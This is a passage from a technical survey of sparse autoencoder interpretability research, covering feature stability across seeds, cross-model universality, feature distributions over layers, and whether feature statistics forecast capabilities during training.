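When a feature doesn't return, the new dictionary may still represent its content. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent a family of concepts, and one dictionary covers that plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any vector in the plane is a sum of at most two of these features, each multiplied by a positive number. A second dictionary could do the same with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is then 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other dictionary, so its best-match cosine is 0.5. None of the three counts as shared, although both dictionaries describe the same plane.

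Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features had an effective rank of 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other dictionaries. Some of that overlap is expected by chance, since a random subspace with 59% of the layer's dimensions, or about 450, contains on average 59% of an unrelated vector's squared length.

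A second test gives better evidence. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7 on both. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a particular region of the activation space, whichever seed produced them.

Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the underlying features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although different seeds learned subspaces for them that were clearly more alike than random ones. This shows that crowding many features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, but they do not claim that it causes all the instability in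 real models.

Comparing subspaces as well as individual features would therefore reduce false alarms about features that seem to disappear between checkpoints.

### Sparsity, training data and stability

The choice of dictionary strongly affects how many features are stable. These results all come from layer 7 of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 16,384 features. In the JumpReLU variant, each feature has its own learned threshold for becoming active.

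| Dictionary | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

At a similar sparsity level, dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones. Since the model and layer were the same throughout, the share of stable features depends on how the dictionary is trained as well as on the model.

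In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues found a much larger effect of k. They trained three TopK dictionaries at each of three values of k on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead, but this explains only part of the drop, because just 16% of the live features were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold for each k did not eliminate the difference. One likely reason is that the layer has only 512 dimensions, so a limit of 256 active features hardly restricts which directions the dictionary can use.

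More training data makes features more reproducible but doesn't remove the effect of the seed. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

A dictionary can reconstruct well without having had enough data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A feature has a consistent partner if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction give the same reference feature. It is strictly matched if both cosine similarities also exceed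 0.7.

| Dictionary | Tokens | Consistent partner | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, when only 2% of BatchTopK features were strictly matched. Consistent pairing is weak evidence that two features are the same. In one such pair with moderate cosine similarities, the small dictionary's feature responded to medical words and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

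The shares of features with a consistent partner may also overstate how many would return with a different seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two dictionaries had started from the same random weights. If they did, the comparison isolates the effect of the amount of data, and changing the seed as well could lower the shares further.

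The seed experiments also did not vary the order of the data. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. each trained all their dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Lim et al. note that this probably makes features easier to match.

### Predicting stability from a single dictionary

Training 96 dictionaries per checkpoint would be expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one. They fitted a simple classifier to six statistics of each feature:

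- how often it is active;
- its average value when active;
- how much the reconstruction worsens without it;
- the length of its encoder vector;
- its encoder bias;
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten most similar directions in the same dictionary.

They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At k = 64, all six statistics together reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor at 0.816, but it overlaps with the other five statistics, which together still reached 0.837.

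Features in crowded regions were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seems easier to find from every seed, while a crowded region allows more ways to place the features. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that always get many features. Feature splitting could also contribute, because several narrow features for one topic often point in similar directions. If so, the splits would tend to recur from seed to seed.

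Crowding might also predict stability for a trivial reason. In a crowded region, a feature could easily find some direction within the threshold even if it had no true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked this in two ways:

- They rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the first dictionary. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7. They therefore labelled the best-matching features as stable until the share was the same as before, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501).
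- They compared when matched features were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, whereas a feature's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

These checks strongly suggest that the matches are real. They also limit how far different choices of direction within a shared subspace can explain the stable features, but such choices could still explain the unstable ones.

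The classifier transferred well between related models. When trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, while a classifier trained on Pythia-410M's own stability labels scored 0.831. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model, but only 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than chance. It transferred poorly between stages of dictionary training. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 after a billion. To compare checkpoints with it, researchers would therefore have to train every dictionary for the same number of tokens and test whether its predictions hold early in the model's own training.

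An alternative is to build a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, and scored slightly higher on two quality tests and slightly lower on two others. Some of its features became less reproducible during the training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

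### From universal neurons to paired features

Researchers looked for recurring units in separately trained networks well before sparse autoencoders became common. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, trace their definition of universality to a 2020 essay on circuits, which proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues, who correlated the activity of individual neurons and found some "universal neurons" that recur across language models. Some vision models contain detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, and neuroscientists have found similar detectors in mice.

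Universality can be strong or weak. In the strong form, similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they follow the same general principles but implement them differently. Lan and colleagues look for evidence of the weak form by asking whether features have similar relations to one another in two models, even if their directions differ. Their method has four steps:

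1. Run the same text through both models and record when each feature is active. The models must share a tokenizer, so that each token in one corresponds to a token in the other.
2. Pair every feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens have no word in common, and cases in which several features share a partner.
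4. Compare the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in the two models.

The last step uses two measures that do not depend on the models' coordinate systems. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) extracts the main directions of variation in each set, finds the combinations that correlate best across the paired features, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model and compares how the two lists rank the pairs. Suppose features for Monday and Tuesday are 1 unit apart in one model, and they are 5 and 6 units from a feature for carrots. If the corresponding distances in the other model are 2, 9 and 11, RSA gives a perfect score of 1 because the order is the same.

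Middle layers were the most similar. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, which fell to 0.009 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, but shuffling also reduced it almost to zero. The first layer showed no significant similarity in any comparison.

The analysis was repeated for groups of related features. Between middle layers of two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for features about emotions, 0.72 for countries and 0.59 for time. In a pair of Gemma models, the score for countries was only 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

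These scores describe only part of each dictionary, because the filters typically left about 20% of the pairs. The filtering also strongly affects the scores. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing features that shared a partner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. The Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens, so a feature active on 0.1% of tokens would have fired about 23 times, which makes it more likely to correlate by chance with one of thousands of candidates.

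Shuffling tests whether the pairing matters, but two models could still have well-matched features merely because both process the same text. Lan and colleagues checked this by comparing dictionaries for Pythia-70M with dictionaries for a copy with random weights. The similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, so most of the similarity between trained models seems to come from training. Still, comparing two untrained models would show more directly how much similarity shared text can produce.

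The main gap in the evidence is the effect of the seed. For two dictionaries fitted to Pythia-70M from different seeds, the average SVCCA score between corresponding layers was 0.376, compared with 0.70 for two different Gemma models. The Pythia score may be low because those dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as the public ones. In a one-layer model trained on simple stories, two seeds gave a score of 0.94. Because the scores for different seeds range from 0.376 to 0.94, they can't show how much of the difference between the Gemma models comes from their dictionaries.

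### One dictionary for four language models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids the pairing step. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four base models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights. Because the models have different tokenizers, the researchers first located points at which all four had read exactly the same text. As in a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of 32,768 features.

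On each token, the dictionary selects 128 features for all the models at once:

selected features = TopK(a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖)

Here aₘ lists the feature values that model m's encoder produces, before any selection. Dividing each list by its norm gives the models equal influence. In a trial without this step, the Gemma model had 93% of the influence because its activations were much larger. Half the time during training, features are selected using only one randomly chosen model, so the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing the other three models' activations from each model's feature values.

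The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each of the four models independently selected 128 features for the same text, about 59 were common to all four. Randomly reassigning the features among others of similar frequency would leave only about three in common.

Ognev and colleagues also made the comparison across seeds that is needed to interpret the SVCCA results. They correlated the activity of corresponding features on the same text and reported the median correlation across features.

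| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Individual residual-stream coordinates, best matches across models | 0.14 |
| Separate dictionaries, best matches across models | 0.45 |
| Separate dictionaries for one model, best matches across two seeds | 0.77 |
| Shared dictionary, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |

Changing the seed alone reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.77, and changing the model as well reduces it to 0.45. So the seed accounts for a substantial part of the mismatch between models, but not all of it. The seed's exact share is uncertain because the 0.77 comes from a single pair of seeds on the Qwen model.

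The shared dictionary reaches 0.79 across models, which suggests that much of the remaining mismatch arises because separate dictionaries end up with different features, not because the models have little in common. But its training loss rewards agreement. In an earlier experiment, removing the loss term for reconstructing the other models reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap between the passages that most activated a feature. Part of the agreement therefore comes from that term, although a good deal remained without it.

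Ognev and colleagues tested whether the dictionary extends beyond the models it was built for by freezing it and training only a new encoder and decoder for each additional model. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, reached 101% of the variance explained by its own separate dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its ordinary attention layers with a different type, reached 97%. These results are good evidence that the new models contain the information needed to use the existing features, but weaker evidence that they had formed those features themselves, because the new encoder learns to produce the required values.

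The models also seem to use shared features differently, even when the features are active in the same contexts. Ognev and colleagues scored how specific each feature's description was and whether changing the feature had the effect its description implied. The correlation between models was more than 0.9 for the specificity scores but only 0.37 to 0.46 for the effect scores.

### Calibrating similarity scores

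A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would get. Ognev and colleagues illustrate this with the effective number of models that use a feature:

effective number = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²)

Here nₘ is the number of tokens on which model m selects the feature. If all four select it 100 times, the result is 160,000/40,000 = 4. If only one model ever selects it, the result is 1. The observed value of 3.88 seems to show almost complete sharing, but randomly reassigning features of similar frequency already gives 3.65. One simple calibration is to subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible improvement over it:

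(3.88 − 3.65) / (4 − 3.65) ≈ 0.66

By this measure, the agreement is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect, even though 3.88 out of 4 is 97%. The correlation between feature values doesn't need this correction because its chance level was about zero.

Small groups of features can also have inflated scores. In the Pythia comparison by Lan and colleagues, shuffled pairs averaged an SVCCA score of 0.05 for 228 features about time, but 0.15 for 24 features about emotions. Raw scores for groups of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, although the unshuffled score for emotions is still far above 0.15.

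The same problem affects broader claims that neural networks converge. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Lim and colleagues describe a 2026 reassessment by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who found that most of the apparent convergence on global similarity measures disappeared after calibration, while agreement about which data points, such as texts or images, are close neighbours remained. This finding does not directly test whether dictionary features recur, but it suggests that claims about local relations are safer than claims that whole representations are becoming alike.

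Even a calibrated score may partly reflect the fact that the models process the same text. A feature for the word "free" will be active at the same places in any two models that can represent the word, whatever else they have learned. Ognev and colleagues got almost the same agreement on Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on, so the result does not depend on one collection of text. However, all the models processed the same passages. Repeating the comparison with untrained copies of the four models would show how much agreement the passages produce by themselves.

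Stability within one model does pass such a test. The share of stable features collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues fitted dictionaries to a GPT-2 with random weights. For universality, the correlations of Ognev and colleagues have a proper seed comparison, and the SVCCA scores of Lan and colleagues have a partial control for shared text. Both results are well above chance, but neither study establishes how much similarity remains after accounting for both seed effects and shared text.

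### Looking for an abnormal training run

Apart from the copies with random weights, these studies compared finished models that had trained successfully, so they do not show whether a universality score can detect a run that has gone wrong. Telling a trained network from a random one is much easier than finding a partial fault in a model that otherwise works.

The results for Pythia-160M show that a wider dictionary could make shared features look unshared. A small sample could do the same. With 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues classified 1,397 features as specific to one model. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still seemed specific, while 497 turned out to be shared and the rest were too rare to classify. For 66 features that showed little or no agreement between models, they then examined the encoder's response before any selection. Only 24 of these features, or 0.07% of the dictionary,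 responded in just one model. For 21 of the 24, that model was Gemma, whose activations are unusually large.

Some faults would lower the score only if the reference models lacked them. If several developers train on the same flawed web text, the resulting features could recur in every model and look normal. But a new ability could produce features that look abnormal because no reference model has them.

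A direct test would start with several healthy runs of one small model that differ only in the model's seed. Researchers could build a shared dictionary from some of them, freeze it, and attach the others to find the normal range of variation. They could then attach runs with a known fault, such as a corrupted portion of the training data, and repeat the procedure with several dictionary seeds. This would not take much compute for small models, since attaching a model with about a billion weights took Ognev and colleagues less than an hour on one graphics processor.

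The test would have to compare individual features, because good reconstruction can hide large differences in behaviour. Ognev and colleagues attached an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B to the frozen dictionary, which had learned its features only from base models. The frozen dictionary still explained slightly more variance than the model's own dictionary did.

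## What the distribution of features over layers shows

Features differ between layers as well as between models. In language models, early layers have many features for single words and spellings, while later layers have more for broad themes and for what the model is about to write. If training produces this arrangement, the distribution of features over layers might show how a model came to organise its computation. But most such distributions come from a separate dictionary at each layer, so they may also reflect differences between the dictionaries.

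### The shape of the feature cloud

The decoder directions of a dictionary form a cloud of points, one for each feature. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied these clouds in Gemma-2-2B. They first asked whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They split 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active in each block. For each pair of features, they then computed several measures of co-occurrence. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient:

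φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The first feature is active in a₁ blocks and inactive in a₀, and the second is active in b₁ and inactive in b₀. Suppose each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. Then φ is 0 if they share 10 blocks, the number expected by chance, and about 0.44 if they share 50.

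Li and colleagues grouped the features by φ, without using their directions, and called the groups lobes. When they divided the features into two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. A simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its decoder direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. This rules out chance, but it does not show that training created the lobes. Code and English prose use different tokens, so a dictionary for an untrained network might have a code lobe too.

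*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports similar grouping among vectors for 1,036 concepts in three language models. Vectors in the same family had average cosines such as 0.61 and 0.83, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. A clustering algorithm selected the families for their similarity, so high values in one model are expected. The same concepts were about as similar to one another in the other models, which is more informative.

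Li and colleagues also measured the shape of the cloud through the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which give the variance along each of the cloud's main axes. The j-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to j raised to a negative power, and this exponent is the slope. A steeper slope means that fewer axes contain most of the variance. The slope was steepest in the middle layers. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers may compress information into fewer directions to represent abstract concepts efficiently, but say they have not explained why the structure forms. The activations had a much flatter spectrum, so the slope also depends on which directions the dictionary lists.

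Later work has confirmed the power law but not the layer profile. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the measurement with three TopK dictionaries of different widths, all fitted to the second layer of the same model. The last column of the table below shows what each slope implies if the power law holds exactly.

| Study | Layer | Slope | Variance on the 100th axis, relative to the first |
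|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0 | −0.24 | 33% |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | −0.47 | 11% |
| Li and colleagues | 24 | −0.25 | 32% |
| Peter and Søgaard | second layer, three widths | −0.54 to −0.72 | 8% to 4% |

All three slopes from this early layer are steeper than the steepest that Li and colleagues report for a middle layer. They also differ from one another by up to 0.18, almost as much as the 0.23 difference between layers 0 and 12. Some of the gap between the studies may come from fitting different ranges of eigenvalues. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), which tracks such spectra through random and trained image networks, warns that slopes are comparable only when the range is the same. The steep slope in middle layers is therefore weak evidence about how training organised the model.

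### Matching features between layers

Researchers can also follow features from one layer to the next, because a direction in the residual stream can keep its meaning over several layers.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired the features of neighbouring layers one to one, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between their weights. They multiplied each decoder vector by its feature's threshold and divided the encoder weights by it, because activations and the thresholds above which features become active both grow with depth. This rescaling leaves the output unchanged, and it improved the matches, as judged by a language model that compared the features' descriptions.

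Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also looked for where a feature comes from. They took a feature from a layer's output and measured its cosine similarity to the closest feature in each of the dictionaries for the previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output.

| Match in the previous layer | Match in attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
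|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature was carried over |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity does not explain the feature |

Repeating this step layer by layer gives a flow graph of a feature's history. To test whether the links are causal, Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's best match and checked whether the feature switched off. It switched off much more often than when they removed one of the five best matches at random.

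In Gemma-2-2B, many features in layers 0 to 5 had no active source. The pattern was more stable in layers 6 to 15. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more came from the previous layer, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, seem to find the opposite in GPT-2 Small. They matched features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 over 10 million tokens. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in later layers, though one feature for panic persisted through the first six layers.

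Much of this disagreement probably comes from the matching rules. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same public GPT-2 dictionaries but accepted any match with a cosine above 0.3, and found that 60–70% of features persisted from one later layer to the next. Laptev and colleagues also counted a feature each time it was active, which gives frequently active features more weight, while Balcells and colleagues counted each feature once.

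The break after the first layer is clearer. Cho and colleagues found no close match in the second layer for 87% of first-layer features in GPT-2 and 83% in Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that the first layer mainly identifies tokens, before attention has brought in much context.

A feature with no match in the next layer may have left the model, or the next layer's dictionary may have missed it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing directions in the next layer's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, so they suspect that such features split or merged. Their check would not detect a feature whose direction had changed. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares features by the tokens on which they are active instead of by their directions, and represents each token by its activations from a shared set of layers.

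### Removing single-token features at each depth

Matching shows where features persist but not whether the model depends on them. Cho and colleagues tested for this dependence with single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. These are easy to compare across dictionaries because the word identifies the feature.

They removed one feature at a time wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that feature's word. As a control, they removed other features of similar activation strength from the same dictionary. In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls. They also read predictions directly from the layer where they had removed the feature. The last column gives the share of features whose word stayed within twice its original rank in those predictions. A high share suggests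 that other features compensate.

| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant effect | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
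| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Features' direct effect on the output grew with depth. With the BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop in the word's score was 0.006 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 for those in the last. Disruption to later layers decreased with depth and was about 16 times larger for features in the first quarter than for those in the last. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features support later processing, while late features shape the output directly.

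Simpler explanations account for part of both trends. Early features have more layers after them to disrupt. In addition, the score measures how strongly the model predicts the word as the next token, whereas an early feature usually identifies the current token. Removing the feature may therefore barely change the score, even if the model needs it for something else.

The Llama Scope features seem much more replaceable than the others, but Cho and colleagues tested them only on Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models. Gemma-3-1B allows a fairer comparison because two dictionary families were tested on it. Removing single-token features had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with one family and 18 of 25 with the other. The causal profile therefore also depends on the dictionary. The activation rule alone does not explain such differences, because a controlled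 comparison of two rules at one layer of Gemma-2-2B gave the opposite result.

A sparse autoencoder's random seed may matter less in later layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature learned with one seed affects the output of DINOv2, an image model, in much the same way as removing its match from another seed. The share of matched pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

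### Features shared between languages

The share of features in each layer that are active on the same content in different languages is the layer statistic most plausibly tied to an ability. A model that represents "small" the same way in English, French and Chinese could apply what it learns in one language to the others.

Lindsey and colleagues first studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small" in the three languages. Of the 27 features they identified in the language-independent parts of the computation, 20 were active in all three versions. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three. When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. The replacement needed about six times the features' normal strength,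 but it showed that the model can use the same features in different languages.

They then measured sharing more widely, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one

If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 40 of these are shared, the overlap is 40 out of 160 distinct features, or 25%. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

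Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This makes sense if early layers convert words into concepts and late layers convert concepts back into words. Languages also shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high.

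The amount of sharing differs between the two models, so the method alone does not determine it. The direction of the difference fits the idea that more capable models use more general concepts. But comparing two models cannot establish a trend with size, because they may also differ in their training data, length of training and dictionaries. For example, a wider dictionary might split one shared concept into a separate feature for each language, which would reduce the overlap. The comparison also does not show that more sharing makes a model better at using knowledge across languages. Testing that would require measuring both in a series of models or checkpoints.

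In a September 2025 follow-up, Anthropic found that the overlap also rises with the length of the text. Stray activations might accumulate in longer samples, which would be a fault of the dictionary, or the model might build a fuller understanding as it reads. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the first and last sentences, which have similar lengths on average, of translated paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. Both results favour the second explanation.

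*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares training data with better controls by retraining models on different mixtures of English and other languages. The models formed shared representations even when no language dominated, so sharing does not require English-heavy data. The experiment does not test the effect of model size.

### When a layer profile reflects the quality of the fit

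The main objection to layer profiles is that separately fitted dictionaries differ in quality. A layer may seem to have few persistent features because its dictionary is poor. Similarly, the share of dead features can vary between layers even when nothing is wrong with the model.

Balagansky and colleagues found that almost none of their matched pairs in the early layers of Gemma 2 had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Their main explanation is that sparsity varies widely among the public dictionaries for early layers, although early features may also be harder to describe. Li and colleagues used dictionaries from the same collection, so uneven sparsity could have affected their slopes too. Laptev and colleagues suspected that the way they trained their dictionaries might explain why so few features came from attention, but they saw a somewhat similar pattern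 in dictionaries for a Llama model.

One solution is to use the same dictionary at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They standardised the activations and used a relative error so that layers with large activations would not dominate. The autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as single-layer autoencoders did.

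On any one token, most features were active at a single layer, but that layer changed from token to token. The expected pattern was that a feature would switch on at some layer and stay on. A profile that assigns every feature to one layer would miss the changes between tokens. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 6 on the rest. Its layer number has a variance of 4 over all those tokens but 0 within each token. In the Pythia models, variation within individual features made up 54–88% of the total variation in layer number, and only about 1–10% of it occurred within single tokens.

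Sharing a dictionary assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The 54–88% figure still depends on the method, since it fell to about 37–41% when Lawson and colleagues first transformed each layer's activations to resemble the last layer's.

A crosscoder gives each feature its own decoder vector at every layer, so the feature's direction can differ between layers. It also avoids learning the same feature repeatedly, which *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a common problem with separate dictionaries. But each feature has only one activation value per token, shared across all layers, so that value cannot show at which layer the feature was active. *fmxcoders* reports that decoder norms are spread evenly over layers, which makes them an unreliable substitute.

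Matched controls address the objection more directly. Comparing translations with unrelated paragraphs helps because features that are active on almost all text would raise the overlap for both. Another control is to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Heap and colleagues did this for token entropy and found that it varied with depth differently in the two. Neither the peak in slope nor the lobes have yet been shown to differ in this way.

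## Whether early feature statistics predict later capabilities

A difference between trained and untrained networks shows that training changed something, but developers also want to know what a model will soon be able to do. They could use feature histories to describe, once a run is over, how an ability emerged, to detect the ability as it forms, or to predict it before it appears in the model's behaviour. Only a prediction gives them time to act, and it has to be made without data from later in the run.

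A statistic can correlate strongly with when a capability appears even if it only detects the capability as it forms, rather than predicting it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds, and recorded when each learned to copy repeated text. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models by when they learned this almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But every model took at least 5,650 steps to learn it, and the rule typically raised its alarm only 50 steps beforehand, when the ability was already forming.

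Howe therefore judges a forecast by how early it gives a warning, how often it raises false alarms, how often the true date falls within its stated range, and whether a rule fixed in advance works on new runs. Most work on features has only tried to describe what happened.

### When a feature matters for grammar

*Crosscoding Through Time* examines when individual features begin to matter for subject–verb agreement. It first selects checkpoints near sharp changes in accuracy or in the middle layer's activations. For Pythia-1B, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. It then fits crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs or triplets of these checkpoints.

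A feature's decoder norm may show that it is present, but not that the model uses it for grammar. The paper therefore measures each feature's indirect effect (IE). Let m be the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the correct one. The IE is the increase in m when the feature's value is set to zero, so a positive IE means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect then compares checkpoints:

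relative IE at checkpoint t = |IE(t)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

If a feature's effects are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, its relative effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks equally important at both. The effects are also estimated from gradients, so they may not be causal.

These four features from Pythia-1B show the range of histories.

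| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last two checkpoints had similar accuracy and mostly shared the same top features. But many features mattered at only one of them, so the model kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had stopped improving. The history of the "man" feature is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped using it and started again, or another feature may have represented the same content in between.

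The multilingual model BLOOM-1B developed more features that work across languages as it trained. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. By 341 billion tokens, the ten most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between languages, especially between languages written in Latin script. The overlap had dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, even though accuracy was already similar to its final level. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of those responded to punctuation.

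This method could not have predicted any of these changes, because it selects checkpoints using changes that have already happened and includes the final checkpoint in the comparison. Describing the changes takes fairly little compute. For a model with a billion weights, a crosscoder takes about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three.

### How a bilingual model becomes bilingual

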